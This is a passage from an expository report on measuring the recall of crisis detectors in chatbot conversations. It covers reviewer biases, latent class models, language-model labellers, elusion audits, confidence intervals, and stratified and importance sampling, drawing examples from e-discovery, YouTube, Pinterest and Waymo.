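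Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one, but don't consistently become worse at telling targets from other things. Professionals were not clearly less affected than novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the pooled estimate may be somewhat too high.

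The effect was stronger when people learned after each case whether they had been right, perhaps because the feedback kept them aware of how rare targets were. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), 803 people labeled images of skin lesions. Lower prevalence led to more missed cancers with feedback but made no significant difference without it. In some classification tasks without feedback, the effect reverses, and people accept more doubtful cases as targets become rarer.

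This makes it hard to predict how people will err when they audit unflagged conversations, since they rarely get feedback. They might start to see crises in ordinary sadness, which would add false misses. But they also know crises will be rare, and that knowledge alone may make them overlook some. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells without feedback but were told the prevalence in advance. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of those. All of these studies used images, so the size of the effect when people read conversations is uncertain.

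### Double review, adjudication and planted cases

An operator can have several people read each conversation, but the result depends on how it combines their answers. Suppose three reviewers each recognise a veiled crisis 30% of the time and wrongly label 0.1% of harmless conversations, all independently. If a conversation counts as a crisis when any one of them says so, they catch 66% of the veiled crises but add nearly 3,000 false misses in the running example. If a majority must agree, they add only about three false misses but catch just 22% of the veiled crises, fewer than one reviewer working alone. In the blood-cell experiment, Epping and colleagues likewise found that, at 10% prevalence, a majority vote of seven students missed more cancerous cells than the average student did.

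Experiments on double reading are inconclusive. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it didn't.

*Adjudication* means that an expert rereads the conversations that reviewers labelled as crises or disagreed about. It efficiently removes false misses, which make the detector look worse. In the example with 989 false misses, the expert would read 1,189 conversations instead of 989,210. But nobody rereads the conversations that every reviewer passed, so the crises they all overlooked stay hidden, which makes the detector look better.

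An operator can also plant known crises in the queue and tell reviewers afterwards whether they caught them. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Becker and colleagues had students look for a rare letter T among Ls. Adding extra displays that always contained a T, with feedback, helped the students find more of the Ts in the regular displays without raising false alarms. In a second experiment with two different target letters, detection improved more for the letter that was planted more often. Planting many explicit crises may therefore do little to help reviewers notice veiled ones.

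Operators can also use planted cases to measure how much reviewers overlook, as Evans and colleagues suggest for breast screening. If reviewers recognise 70% of the planted crises and count 140 real misses, the best estimate of the total number of real misses is 140 ÷ 0.7, or 200. This works only if the planted crises are as hard to recognise as the real misses, which an operator can't easily check if it has never seen most of its misses.

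Epping and colleagues asked some of the 290 users of a medical labelling app to give the probability that a cell was cancerous, instead of answering yes or no. They then used cells with known answers to correct for the users' tendency to guess too low, both individually and as a group. When 20% of the cells were cancerous, groups of nine missed about 9% of them after this correction, while groups answering yes or no missed 28%. The corrected groups had a false-alarm rate of about 3%, which is low for that task but would produce nearly 30,000 false misses in the running example.

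### Estimating errors without a perfect standard

All of these remedies rely on someone whose labels are right. In 1980 Siu Hui and Stephen Walter published a method that doesn't. It uses a *latent class model*, which treats each case's true status as unknown and every test or reviewer as an imperfect indicator of it.

Factory inspection illustrates the basic idea. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, explain that one inspector's count isn't enough to estimate both how common defects are and how many the inspector misses, because a low count could mean few defects or a poor inspector. Two independent inspectors make it possible to estimate both.

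Hui and Walter's method applies two tests to the same cases in two populations with different prevalence. The tests could be a detector and a human reviewer, and the populations could be users of a general chatbot and users of a mental-health app. Each case is positive on both tests, neither, only the first, or only the second. The shares of these four outcomes must add up to 100%, so each population supplies three independent numbers, or six in total. That is just enough to solve for the six unknowns, which are the recall and specificity of each test and the prevalence in each population.

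The method assumes that each test has the same recall and specificity in both populations, which is doubtful if one has more veiled crises than the other. It also assumes *conditional independence*, meaning that among real crises, the reviewer is equally likely to recognise those the detector flagged and those it missed. (The same must hold for errors on harmless cases.)

Veiled crises violate this assumption because both the detector and the reviewer tend to miss them. In the earlier mix, the detector flags 90% of the 800 explicit crises and 40% of the 200 veiled ones. If the reviewer recognises 95% of the explicit crises and 20% of the veiled ones, and neither raises false alarms, the reviewer finds 800 crises, of which the detector has flagged 700. The model would then estimate the detector's recall at 700 ÷ 800, or 87.5%, when it is really 80%.

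The data would not reveal the mistake, because a model with six unknowns can fit six numbers perfectly even when its assumptions are false. Using four tests in one population gives 15 numbers for nine unknowns, which leaves some room to check the fit. But if all four tests miss the same veiled crises, the model will still count those as harmless.

### Language models as labellers

Language models can read far more conversations than people can, and some agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with one another. Bentley and colleagues compared four models with their clinicians' consensus and found alphas of 0.77 to 0.82. But the models recognised only 77% to 85% of the chatbot behaviour that the clinicians considered potentially very harmful.

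Asking the same model to judge a conversation again adds little, because it mostly repeats its mistakes. When each model rated the same conversations five times, its alpha with itself was between 0.92 and 0.98. The judge's four checks in the Ash study may therefore all have missed the same crises. If the judge found 95% of the crises that the detector caught but only half of those that the detector missed, the detector's miss rate would be 25%, not the 15% calculated earlier.

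A language model can also get the total right while getting many individual cases wrong. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that the model Zephyr labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hate speech, which was exactly the true share. The model missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly labelled 23.9% of the benign ones, but these errors cancelled out in the total.

A small set of expert labels can correct some of these errors. Suppose a language model reads the 989,210 unflagged conversations in the running example and labels 1,500 as crises, of which 150 are real. Experts who read a random 300 of the 1,500 would confirm about 30, giving an estimate of 150 real misses, with a sampling range of roughly 100 to 200. In a few days of reading, the experts could correct for the 1,350 conversations that the model wrongly labeled as crises.

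The other 50 real misses are among the 987,710 conversations that the language model labelled harmless. The experts would have to read about 20,000 of these conversations, on average, to find one miss, so these labelling errors go uncorrected.

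## Random audits of the cases a detector did not flag

An operator can estimate how many crises its detector misses by having people read a random sample of the conversations it did not flag. This method needs no second model and few assumptions, but crises are so rare among unflagged conversations that the sample usually has to be very large.

### How an audit works

1. Choose a period, such as one month, and keep the detector's model and threshold fixed throughout it. Define what counts as one case and as a crisis, and record the number of unflagged conversations, *U*.
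2. Draw *n* of those conversations with a random-number generator, so that each has the same chance of selection. Conversations that users reported or staff happened to notice don't belong in the sample.
3. Mix the sample with flagged conversations and have reviewers label them all without knowing which are which.
4. Divide the number of misses they find, *x*, by *n*. This is the estimated elusion rate.
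5. Multiply that rate by *U* to estimate the total number of misses, *M*.
6. Find the number of real crises among the flags, *T*, by reading all the flags or a random sample of them.

Recall then follows:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{T}{T + M}$$

In the running example, suppose reviewers read 49,500 of the 989,210 unflagged conversations and find ten misses. That scales up to 200 misses among all the unflagged conversations. With 800 verified crises among the flagged conversations, estimated recall is 80%.

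Another random sample of the same size could easily have contained six misses or 15, so the operator also needs an interval. The usual choice is the exact binomial interval, which C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. Its upper end is the elusion rate *p* at which a sample would contain *x* or fewer misses only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k} = 0.025$$

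The lower end of the interval is the miss rate at which a sample would contain *x* or more misses only 2.5% of the time. For ten misses in a sample of 49,500 conversations, the interval runs from about 96 to 368 misses among all unflagged conversations, so recall is between 69% and 89%.

### When reviewers find no misses

If the sample contains no misses, the estimated recall is 100%, which is almost certainly wrong. The *rule of three* instead gives an upper limit on the elusion rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no misses in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below that.

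An audit that finds no misses in 3,000 conversations is therefore consistent with an elusion rate of up to 0.1%. In the running example, a rate of 0.1% would mean 989 misses and a recall of only 45%. The table shows the same calculation for other audit sizes. The last column gives the chance of finding no misses when the unflagged conversations contain 200.

| Conversations read, none a miss | Upper limit on misses | Lower limit on recall | Chance of finding none |
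|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5,935 | 12% | 90% |
| 3,000 | 989 | 45% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 297 | 73% | 13% |
| 30,000 | 99 | 89% | 0.2% |

A clean audit of 30,000 would be impressive, but a detector with 80% recall would almost never get one.

Drug safety researchers face the same problem when a side effect doesn't occur in any trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that regulatory guidance recommends the rule of three in such cases, even though the result can make the side effect look more common than it is. The 989 misses are likewise an upper limit, not an estimate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should check how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before relying on a finding of zero cases. In a crisis audit, the equivalent check is to ask how many misses the reviewers would have overlooked.

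### How many conversations reviewers must read

At one miss per 4,946 unflagged conversations, reviewers would need to read about 49,500 conversations to find ten misses. To estimate the number of misses to within 20%, they would need to find about 96, because the relative margin of error on a count of rare events is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the count. That would take about 475,000 conversations and put the estimated recall between 77% and 83%.

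The figure of 475,000 is too high because the formula assumes an unlimited supply of conversations. Reviewers who read that many would have covered nearly half of the actual supply and would be uncertain only about the rest. Adjusting for this lowers the number they need to read to about 321,000.

*Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard and Webber, 2013) cites an average review speed of about 25 documents per hour in one legal search experiment. At that speed, one person would need about a year to read 49,500 conversations and nearly ten years to read 475,000. Chat conversations may be quicker to read than legal documents, but probably not by enough to make the larger audit routine.

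An operator could also estimate recall by sampling from all conversations, flagged and unflagged, and calculating the share of crises in the sample that the detector flagged. Dimm, in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* (2017), says this usually means finding about 400 relevant documents, which gives recall to within 5 percentage points. At a prevalence of 0.1%, reviewers would have to read about 400,000 conversations to find 400 crises.

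Dimm proposes a test that requires less reviewing, for those who only need to know whether recall is high enough. Applied to crises, reviewers first collect 25 crises. The detector passes if it flagged at least 24 of them and fails if it flagged 14 or fewer. Otherwise the reviewers continue to 50, 100, 200 and if necessary 400 crises, with stricter limits each time. Dimm set the limits so that a detector with less than 70% recall has at most a 2.5% chance of passing, and one with more than 80% has at most a 2.5% chance of failing. Testing a detector with 95% recall would take an average of 34 crises, or about 34,000 conversations. Testing the detector in the running example, which has 80% recall, would take an average of about 183,000 conversations.

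### Combining the two uncertainties

So far *T* has been exactly 800, which requires reading all 10,790 flags. If the operator reads only a sample of them, *T* is uncertain too. As long as neither count is very small, the standard error of recall *r* is approximately

$$r(1-r)\sqrt{c_T^2 + c_M^2}$$

where *c* is the standard error of each estimate as a share of the estimate itself. Suppose reviewers read 500 flags and find 37 crises, which makes *c* for the flags about 16%. If they find ten misses in the unflagged sample, *c* for the misses is about 32%, and recall is 80% give or take 11 points. Knowing *T* exactly would only reduce the margin to 10 points. But if they find 96 misses, the margin is 6 points with the sampled flags and 3 points with all of them, so an operator that has paid for the larger audit should read every flag.

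Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, examined how best to divide reviewers' time between the documents a search retrieved and the rest. In the searches he considered, giving 20% to the retrieved documents and 80% to the rest came reasonably close to producing the narrowest interval for recall. Misses are much rarer in the running example, and the best split there is about 5% for flagged cases and 95% for unflagged ones.

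Webber also found that recall estimates from small samples tend to be too high. In one of his examples, true recall was 25% but the average estimate was 31%. In the running example, an audit of 3,000 would usually turn up zero, one or two misses, giving recall estimates of 100%, 71% or 55%. None of these is close to the true recall of 80%, and the average over many audits would be about 84%. Webber points out that this bias gives people who evaluate their own search a perverse incentive to keep the sample small.

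Webber then simulated large legal searches to compare nine ways of calculating a 95% interval for recall. Such an interval should contain the true recall 95% of the time. Intervals from the simplest method, which treats recall as an ordinary percentage of relevant documents, contained it 70% of the time. Intervals from a method based on the bell curve, which a US research programme had used for its official results, contained it 86% of the time. When the sample of unretrieved documents contains nothing relevant, the bell-curve method gives a recall of 100% with no margin of error, and in one 2009 exercise it gave an upper limit of 107%.

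The method he recommends reached 95%. For each pile, it calculates the probability of every possible number of relevant documents, given what the reviewers found. It then uses those probabilities to draw one number for each pile, calculates recall, and repeats this 40,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. In the legal searches, these intervals were 28 points wide on average, compared with 13 for the simplest method, but the simplest method's intervals missed the true recall far too often.

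### Elusion tests in legal search

Lawyers call an audit of this kind an *elusion test*. According to Oard and Webber, search protocols repeatedly use a sample size of 2,399. That is the 
size needed to guarantee a margin of error of at most 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, whatever share of the documents is relevant. The margin is narrower when few documents are relevant, but in the running example even 0.1 points would amount to 989 conversations.

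The court-ordered test mentioned earlier shows that such a sample may settle little. It suggested that about 530 relevant documents remained in a discard pile, but the exact interval around that estimate runs from about 70 to 2,000. Favro, the court's special master, recounts in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute Re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (2023) that Deal Genius, a company in a patent dispute with O2COOL, had redone its email searches and handed over 54 documents. Counting only those 54 as found, recall was about 9%, with an interval from 3% to 45%. But Deal Genius had also produced more than 2,000 documents earlier in the dispute, and including those would raise the recall estimate to nearly 80% without changing the elusion rate of 0.08%.

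Favro concluded from other evidence that the search was incomplete. One additional search term had turned up 28 more documents, all relevant and none in the sample. He ordered the company to review the results of another search term.

In Favro's example, the two sides might agree to stop searching if the elusion rate is below 2%, though he warns that this may not be enough when relevant documents are rare. In the running example, a detector that never flagged anything would have an elusion rate of 0.1% and would pass. An operator could also halve its elusion rate by adding a million homework chats to the unflagged pile, without catching any more crises. Favro suspected something similar in the Deal Genius case, where the discard pile may have included hundreds of thousands of emails from outside the relevant period.

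Elusion tests estimate recall more precisely when relevant documents are more common. In an example from ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, reviewers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078, which puts recall between 83% and 99%. These figures imply that the search had already found about 4,000 relevant documents and left about 100,000 documents in the discard pile. In the running example, three finds would put recall between 9% and 57%.

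### What an elusion test leaves out

A test of the discard pile doesn't count relevant documents that the software found but a reviewer then rejected. In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* (2026), Douglas Forrest gives a hypothetical case in which sampling only the unread discard pile suggests a recall of 76%. Also sampling the documents that reviewers accepted and those they rejected lowers the estimate to 37%, mostly because the reviewers had wrongly rejected about 300,000 documents.

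Forrest works for an e-discovery company and has advised plaintiffs, who generally want more thorough searches, but he cites real cases. In a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, the search software reported 100% recall because a sample of the documents it discarded contained nothing relevant. An expert who read a random sample of the entire collection, without knowing how the software or the reviewers had classified each document, measured recall at 64%. Courts handling lawsuits over Uber and over insulin prices have rejected plans to test only the discarded documents.

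The same gap can arise when human moderators check a crisis detector's flags. In the earlier grooming example, moderators wrongly dismissed 160 crises. An audit of unflagged conversations would not include them, so the operator has to sample the dismissed flags too.

Some legal teams use a stricter rule called *accept on zero*, under which a search passes only if the sample contains no relevant documents. For a search with less than 70% recall to have at most a 2.5% chance of passing, the sample size must be about 12 divided by the prevalence, or 12,000 conversations in the running example. Dimm objects that good searches usually fail this test too. A search is more likely to fail than pass unless its recall is above 94%, and a detector with 80% recall would pass only about one time in 12.

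After failing an audit, teams often improve the search and test again with a new sample. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that stopping at the first success biases the result, because a lucky sample is more likely to end the process. If an operator audited the unchanged detector in the running example three times, with a new sample of 3,000 each time, there would be a 91% chance that at least one audit found no misses. An operator that wants to test repeatedly can set the limits in advance to allow for it, as Dimm does, and should publish every audit either way.

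### Repeat users, deletions and changing detectors

Misses often cluster, since one person may have many similar conversations. Clustering doesn't make the estimate for a given month worse if the operator samples individual conversations at random, but it may be more convenient to sample users and read everything they wrote. Suppose each user has ten conversations, and the 200 misses belong to 20 people. Reviewers who read all the conversations of 5,000 users, 50,000 in total, would still find ten misses on average. But in more than a third of such audits, they would find none, because the sample would include none of the 20 people. An operator that samples users should calculate the interval from the differences between users, treating each user as a single observation.

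Clustering also makes it harder to generalise from one month to the next. If most misses come from 20 people, the number of misses could change a lot when a few of them leave, even if the detector stays the same.

Duplicates distort the recall estimate when the operator removes them from only the flagged cases or only the unflagged ones. In the Deal Genius case, the second additional search term returned 50 documents, of which only 18 were unique. Suppose 200 of the 800 flagged crises were copies of others, while none of the 200 misses were. Recall would be 80% with the copies and 75% without them. Either figure is defensible as long as the operator treats duplicates the same way in both groups.

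Deletions are harder to deal with. Suppose users delete 10% of the unflagged conversations before the audit, including 60 of the 200 misses, perhaps because people are more likely to delete what they wrote in distress. Reviewers can then find only the other 140. If the operator kept all the flagged conversations, estimated recall would be 85%. Scaling up the number of misses to account for the deleted 10% would only lower the estimate to 84%, because misses were more common among the deleted conversations than among the remaining unflagged ones. The operator could reduce this error by sampling every day instead of at the end of the month, though it should presumably still honour users' deletions.

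Operators also change their detectors often, as OpenAI did when it adjusted its thresholds. If recall was 90% in the first half of a month and 70% in the second, with equally many crises in each, an audit of the whole month would give about 80%, which overstates the recall of the detector now in use. Operators can sometimes run the current version on the old conversations and audit what it leaves unflagged. But if engineers trained that version on misses from an earlier audit, those conversations are no longer a fair test of it.

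### Who may read the unflagged conversations

In an audit, reviewers read private conversations without the grounds for suspicion that a flag would give, and nearly all of these conversations turn out to be harmless. Removing names helps, but people can still reveal who they are when they describe their lives to a chatbot. Sampling more heavily where the detector's score is high could considerably reduce how much reviewers have to read.

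One solution is to audit only the conversations of users who have agreed to it, as the Ash researchers did, but this limits the size of the audit. If 20% of users in the running example agreed, they would have about 198,000 unflagged conversations, of which about 40 would be misses. Even if these users were typical and reviewers read every conversation, the estimate of misses for the whole service could range from roughly 150 to 250.

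The volunteers may well not be typical users. People who keep their suicidal thoughts secret from everyone they know might be less willing to let a stranger read their conversations, and they might also write in the indirect way that detectors tend to miss. The audit would then overestimate recall, and reading more conversations from the same volunteers wouldn't correct the error. The operator can compare flag rates between volunteers and other users, but flags cover only the crises the detector can recognise.

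The operator of an end-to-end encrypted service can't read unflagged messages, so it can't randomly audit them unless users choose to share them.

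## Auditing more heavily where misses are likely

Reviewers in a random audit spend nearly all their time on harmless conversations. They would find more misses with the same amount of reading if they looked mainly where misses are likely. An operator can have a second model score each unflagged conversation for how much it resembles a crisis, then sample the high-scoring ones more often. The operator then weights each miss to correct for the uneven sampling.

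In *stratified sampling*, the operator sorts the conversations into groups called strata, for example by score, and reads a random sample of a chosen size from each. In *importance sampling*, the operator selects each conversation with a probability that rises with its score.

### How the weights work

Let *π*ᵢ be the chance that conversation *i* enters the sample. The estimated number of misses is

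$$\hat{M} = \sum_{\text{misses found}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

A miss with a 1 in 10 chance of selection counts as ten, because for each one that reviewers find, about nine like it go unread. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published this estimator in 1952. When conversations are sampled by stratum, the chance of selection, *π*ᵢ, is the number of reviews in the stratum divided by the number of conversations in it.

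The estimate is right on average even if the score is poor, provided the operator knows each conversation's chance of selection and none of those chances is zero. Each miss has a chance *π*ᵢ of adding 1 ÷ *π*ᵢ to the total and otherwise adds nothing, so it adds exactly 1 on average. A miss with no chance of selection always adds nothing, whatever its weight.

What a poor score costs is precision. If conversations enter the sample independently, the variance of the estimate is

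$$\text{Var}(\hat{M}) = \sum_{\text{all misses}} \left(\frac{1}{\pi_i} - 1\right)$$

and stratified sampling gives almost the same figure when misses are rare. A miss with a 1 in 10 chance of selection adds 9 to the variance, and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance adds 999. So the precision of the audit depends mostly on the misses that got low scores.

### Three strata in the running example

Suppose the operator sorts the 989,210 unflagged conversations into three strata by score and has reviewers read 1,000 from each.

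| Stratum | Conversations | Misses | Expected finds | Weight of each find | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 10,000 | 120 | 12 | 10 | 3% |
| Middle | 100,000 | 50 | 0.5 | 100 | 15% |
| Bottom | 879,210 | 30 | 0.03 | 879 | 81% |

The score is good, since the top 1% of conversations contain 60% of the misses. Reviewers measure that stratum fairly well, with most audits estimating between about 60 and 180 misses there. The overall estimate has a standard error of 180 misses. A simple random sample of 3,000 conversations would have a standard error of 256, and reducing that to 180 would take about 6,100 reviews, so stratifying roughly halves the number of reviews needed. The standard error is still nearly as large as the 200 misses the operator is trying to count.

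Most of that error comes from the bottom stratum. In about 97% of audits, reviewers find no misses there, and the estimates average 170 misses, which implies a recall of about 82%. In the other 3%, they find one miss, which adds 879 to the estimate and lowers estimated recall to about 43%. The average over all audits is the correct 200, but an operator runs only one audit and will nearly always get an estimate that includes no misses from the bottom stratum.

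### Intervals that are too narrow

The most likely result is 12 finds in the top stratum and none in the other two, which gives an estimate of 120 misses. The usual bell-curve interval would then run from 56 to 184 and exclude the true number. In this example, such intervals contain the true number in only about 60% of audits instead of the intended 95%. A stratum without finds adds nothing to the calculated variance, even when it causes most of the real variance.

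*Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes the same problem at YouTube, which uses importance sampling to estimate how many videos break its rules. In a simulation with 1,000 reviews, the calculated standard error was on average 40% too small whenever reviewers found no violating videos in the low-risk group. Liu says importance sampling makes this worse because it moves reviews away from the groups where violations are already rarely found. In a second simulation, closer to YouTube's real data, bell-curve intervals performed poorly until the sample reached about 100,000. Liu prefers the stratified Wilson interval, which in effect adds a few imaginary cases to each group, so that a group with no violations found still adds uncertainty to the estimate. This interval was somewhat too wide for small samples, but that seems better than being too narrow.

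Waymo has the same difficulty measuring how often its self-driving cars cause incidents such as traffic jams. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation*, warn that estimates near zero can be misleading when the variance is large. They propose confidence intervals that use the selection probabilities of all reviewed events, while several older methods use only those of the events found to be incidents.

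An operator can also apply the rule of three to the bottom stratum alone. If a review of 1,000 conversations there finds no misses, the stratum could still contain up to about 2,630. Together with the 120 misses from the top stratum, that would make recall as low as 23%. If a simple random audit of 3,000 conversations found no misses, the upper limit for all unflagged conversations would be 989. The stratified audit usually gives a better estimate but a weaker guarantee, because only a third of its reviews come from the stratum that contains 89% of the conversations.

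The estimate from a very small audit can depend heavily on which sampled reports happen to be misses, and this can be hard to see from the result. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) tests a model that searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy. Among the reports that the model labeled negative, reviewers found one miss, with a weight of 4.9, and 27 correct negatives, with a total weight of 1,476.7, which gives a negative predictive value of 99.7%. But the correct negatives had an average weight of about 55, so if one of average weight had been a miss instead, the estimated number of misses would have risen from about 5 to about 60.

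### How far to favour high scores

Reading equal numbers from each stratum oversamples high-scoring conversations here. Liu shows that, for rare events, the best reading rate in each stratum is proportional to the square root of the share of its cases that are positive. Misses are about 350 times as common in the top stratum as in the bottom one, so a conversation in the top stratum should be about 19 times as likely to be read. With 1,000 reviews in each stratum, it is 88 times as likely. The best split of 3,000 reviews is 386 in the top stratum, 793 in the middle one and 1,821 in the bottom one, where reviewers will almost certainly find no misses.

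The table compares this split with other ways to spend 3,000 reviews.

| Plan | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 200 | 256 |
| Three strata, 1,000 reviews each | 200 | 180 |
| Three strata, best split | 200 | 154 |
| Three strata, 1,000 reviews each, useless score | 200 | 398 |
| Top two strata only, 1,500 reviews each | 170 | 63 |

In the fourth row, the score is unrelated to whether a conversation is a crisis, so about 178 of the misses end up in the bottom stratum. The average estimate is still correct, but the standard error is much larger than with no score at all.

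With the best possible plan for these strata, reviewers would have to read about 119,000 conversations, including the whole top stratum, to estimate the number of misses to within 20%, as in the previous section. A simple random audit would require 321,000. Even the smaller audit would take one person more than two years at the speed of legal reviewers.

The last row of the table looks the most precise only because it ignores the bottom stratum. Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, take a similar shortcut when testing image classifiers on rare categories. They sample only from the highest-scoring images, though they widen the range as labels come in. They acknowledge that this can undersample misses but argue that the gain in precision far outweighs the slight bias.

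If the bottom stratum held only 30 misses, skipping it would be right, because being 30 too low matters less than a standard error of 154. But the operator doesn't know how many misses it holds. If it held 300, the plan would still estimate 170 misses on average and put recall at 82%, when true recall was 63%. An operator that skips low-scoring conversations should therefore report its result as a minimum number of misses. Chen and colleagues' method similarly assumes that the software picking out candidate incidents for review never overlooks a real one. They note that giving the other driving segments some chance of review could relax this assumption.

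As a safeguard, Liu suggests drawing part of the sample, usually 10% to 50%, without regard to the score. Drawing half of the 3,000 reviews in the running example this way would cap the weight of any find at about 660. It would also prevent a problem Liu mentions, in which an operator sets sampling rates from past finds, so a stratum with no finds gets a rate of zero and is never sampled again.

### Misses that get low scores from every model

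Even 1,000 reviews of the bottom stratum are unlikely to reveal a large group of misses. If the stratum contained 300 misses, 71% of such audits would find none.

Such a group could easily exist. An operator's labelled crises come mostly from messages its detector flagged, and a second model trained on them may well give low scores to the same veiled messages that the detector missed. Because reviewers read few low-scoring messages, nearly all the misses they find have high scores, which makes the scores look excellent.

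It helps to use scores that rely on different evidence. An operator could put a conversation in the top stratum if any of several models scored it highly, or if the user later contacted support about a crisis. The estimate remains unbiased as long as the operator fixes the rule before the draw and still samples everything else. A miss that none of these signals picks up still has only a small chance of selection, and this kind of audit can raise that chance only by sampling more of the bottom stratum.

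### Tests of stratified sampling

Wei and colleagues tested stratified sampling on their keyword filter, whose recall was only 33%. They trained a language model called RoBERTa to score the comments that the filter had left up, then sorted these by score into eight strata of equal size. Annotators would first label 50 comments from each stratum as a pilot, and the remaining labels would go mainly to large strata with mixed results. (The researchers simulated this by revealing labels that the dataset already contained.)

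The goal was to estimate the elusion rate of 4.1% to within 20%, which would put recall between 28.9% and 37.9%. Simple random sampling needed 2,247 labels. The stratified plan needed about 940, or 58% fewer, although the paper's text describes the reduction as up to half. With ideal strata and an ideal split, which would require knowing the answers in advance, 353 labels would have been enough.

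The reduction in labels needed was smaller, between 15% and 42%, when Wei and colleagues tested their plan on real comments from six Reddit forums, looking for personal attacks that moderators had left up. The scoring model was trained on a different forum, so the test is fairly close to the situation of an operator whose model has never seen most of its misses.

This plan would not transfer directly to crisis detection because misses are much rarer. Toxic comments were about 200 times as common among the unfiltered comments as misses are among the unflagged conversations in the running example. Eight equal strata would contain about 124,000 conversations each. Even if all 200 misses were in the top stratum, a pilot review of 50 conversations from it would find a miss only about 8% of the time. If the pilot finds no misses in any stratum, Wei and colleagues' method divides the remaining reviews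 equally among the strata, which is almost the same as simple random sampling when the strata are equal in size.

A larger pilot or a much narrower top stratum would help. But Kumar and Raj (2016) point out in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* that a large pilot uses up the labels the operator wanted to distribute more cleverly. Wei and colleagues also found that adding strata didn't help at lower prevalence, since each stratum then gets fewer pilot labels.

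### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest has used importance sampling daily for more than a year to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, 2026). Content that Pinterest has removed gets no further views, so the measure is roughly an elusion rate weighted by views.

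Pinterest samples each image or video with a probability proportional to its views that day multiplied by a risk score from the company's existing safety models. It adds a small constant to the score to keep every item's chance above zero, and gives items without a score the day's median. A language model then labels the sample, typically 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each type of violation. Compared with sampling by views alone, using the score increased the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas. Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence confidential, so outsiders can't tell how rare these violations are.

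A sample with more violating items can give a less precise estimate. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violating, and drew samples of 10,000. Multiplying views by the score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Using the fourth power of the score instead raised the share of violating items in the sample from 1.9% to 20%, but made the interval 2.9 times as wide, because a few items with very large weights dominated each estimate.

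Dobi and colleagues also simulated a deteriorating score by making the scores of violating and harmless items harder to tell apart. The interval widened by 27% with moderate deterioration and 63% with severe. Bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value throughout, as the theory predicts.

Weighting cannot correct wrong labels, and a language model's false positives can outnumber the real cases it finds, as human reviewers' can. Pinterest therefore tunes its language model mainly to avoid false positives, and people check a random part of each day's sample. As a rule of thumb, it applies Rogan and Gladen's correction once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In a crisis audit, where real misses may be only 0.02% of unflagged conversations, a language model would need an extremely low false-positive rate to stay below that threshold, so people would have to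 confirm the misses it reports.

### Combining strata and importance sampling

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), two researchers at Amazon, combined the methods in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. They divide the cases into strata, assign reviews to each stratum in proportion to its size, and favour high-scoring cases within it. Stratifying prevents an unlucky draw from over-representing one part of the data, and favouring high scores focuses reviews on likely errors.

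They tried this on six datasets, including a private one of 342,035 cases in which the classifier was wrong 0.44% of the time. For that dataset, the table shows how many times smaller the average squared error was than with simple random sampling. A value of 6 means the design does about as well as a random sample six times the size.

| Design | 500 labels | 2,500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Strata only | 2.6 | 2.4 |
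| Importance sampling only | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Both | 6.3 | 4.5 |

Combining importance sampling with strata was clearly best with 500 labels but no better than importance sampling alone with 2,500. On a small breast cancer dataset, a misleading score made importance sampling slightly worse than random sampling, but adding strata made it better than random sampling. On a set of handwritten digits, adding strata improved the estimate slightly with 40 labels but worsened it with 80.

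These experiments estimated the overall error rate, which counts false alarms as well as misses. An error rate of 0.44% is still about 22 times the elusion rate in the running example. The choice of strata would also matter more in a crisis audit. If an operator used the three score-based strata and allocated reviews in proportion to their size, only 30 of 3,000 reviews would go to the top stratum, and reviewers would usually find none of its 120 misses. The method suits strata based on something other than the score, such as the language of the conversation or the version of the app.

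### Updating the sampling as labels arrive

Adaptive methods update the initial scores as the audit proceeds. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) describes a method in which reviewers label a small batch, and the results are used to re-estimate how likely each remaining case is to be positive. The method then recalculates every case's chance of selection before drawing the next batch. Each positive case found keeps the weight based on its chance of selection when it was drawn. The estimates converge on the true value as long as every relevant case always has some chance of selection and the weights don't become too extreme.

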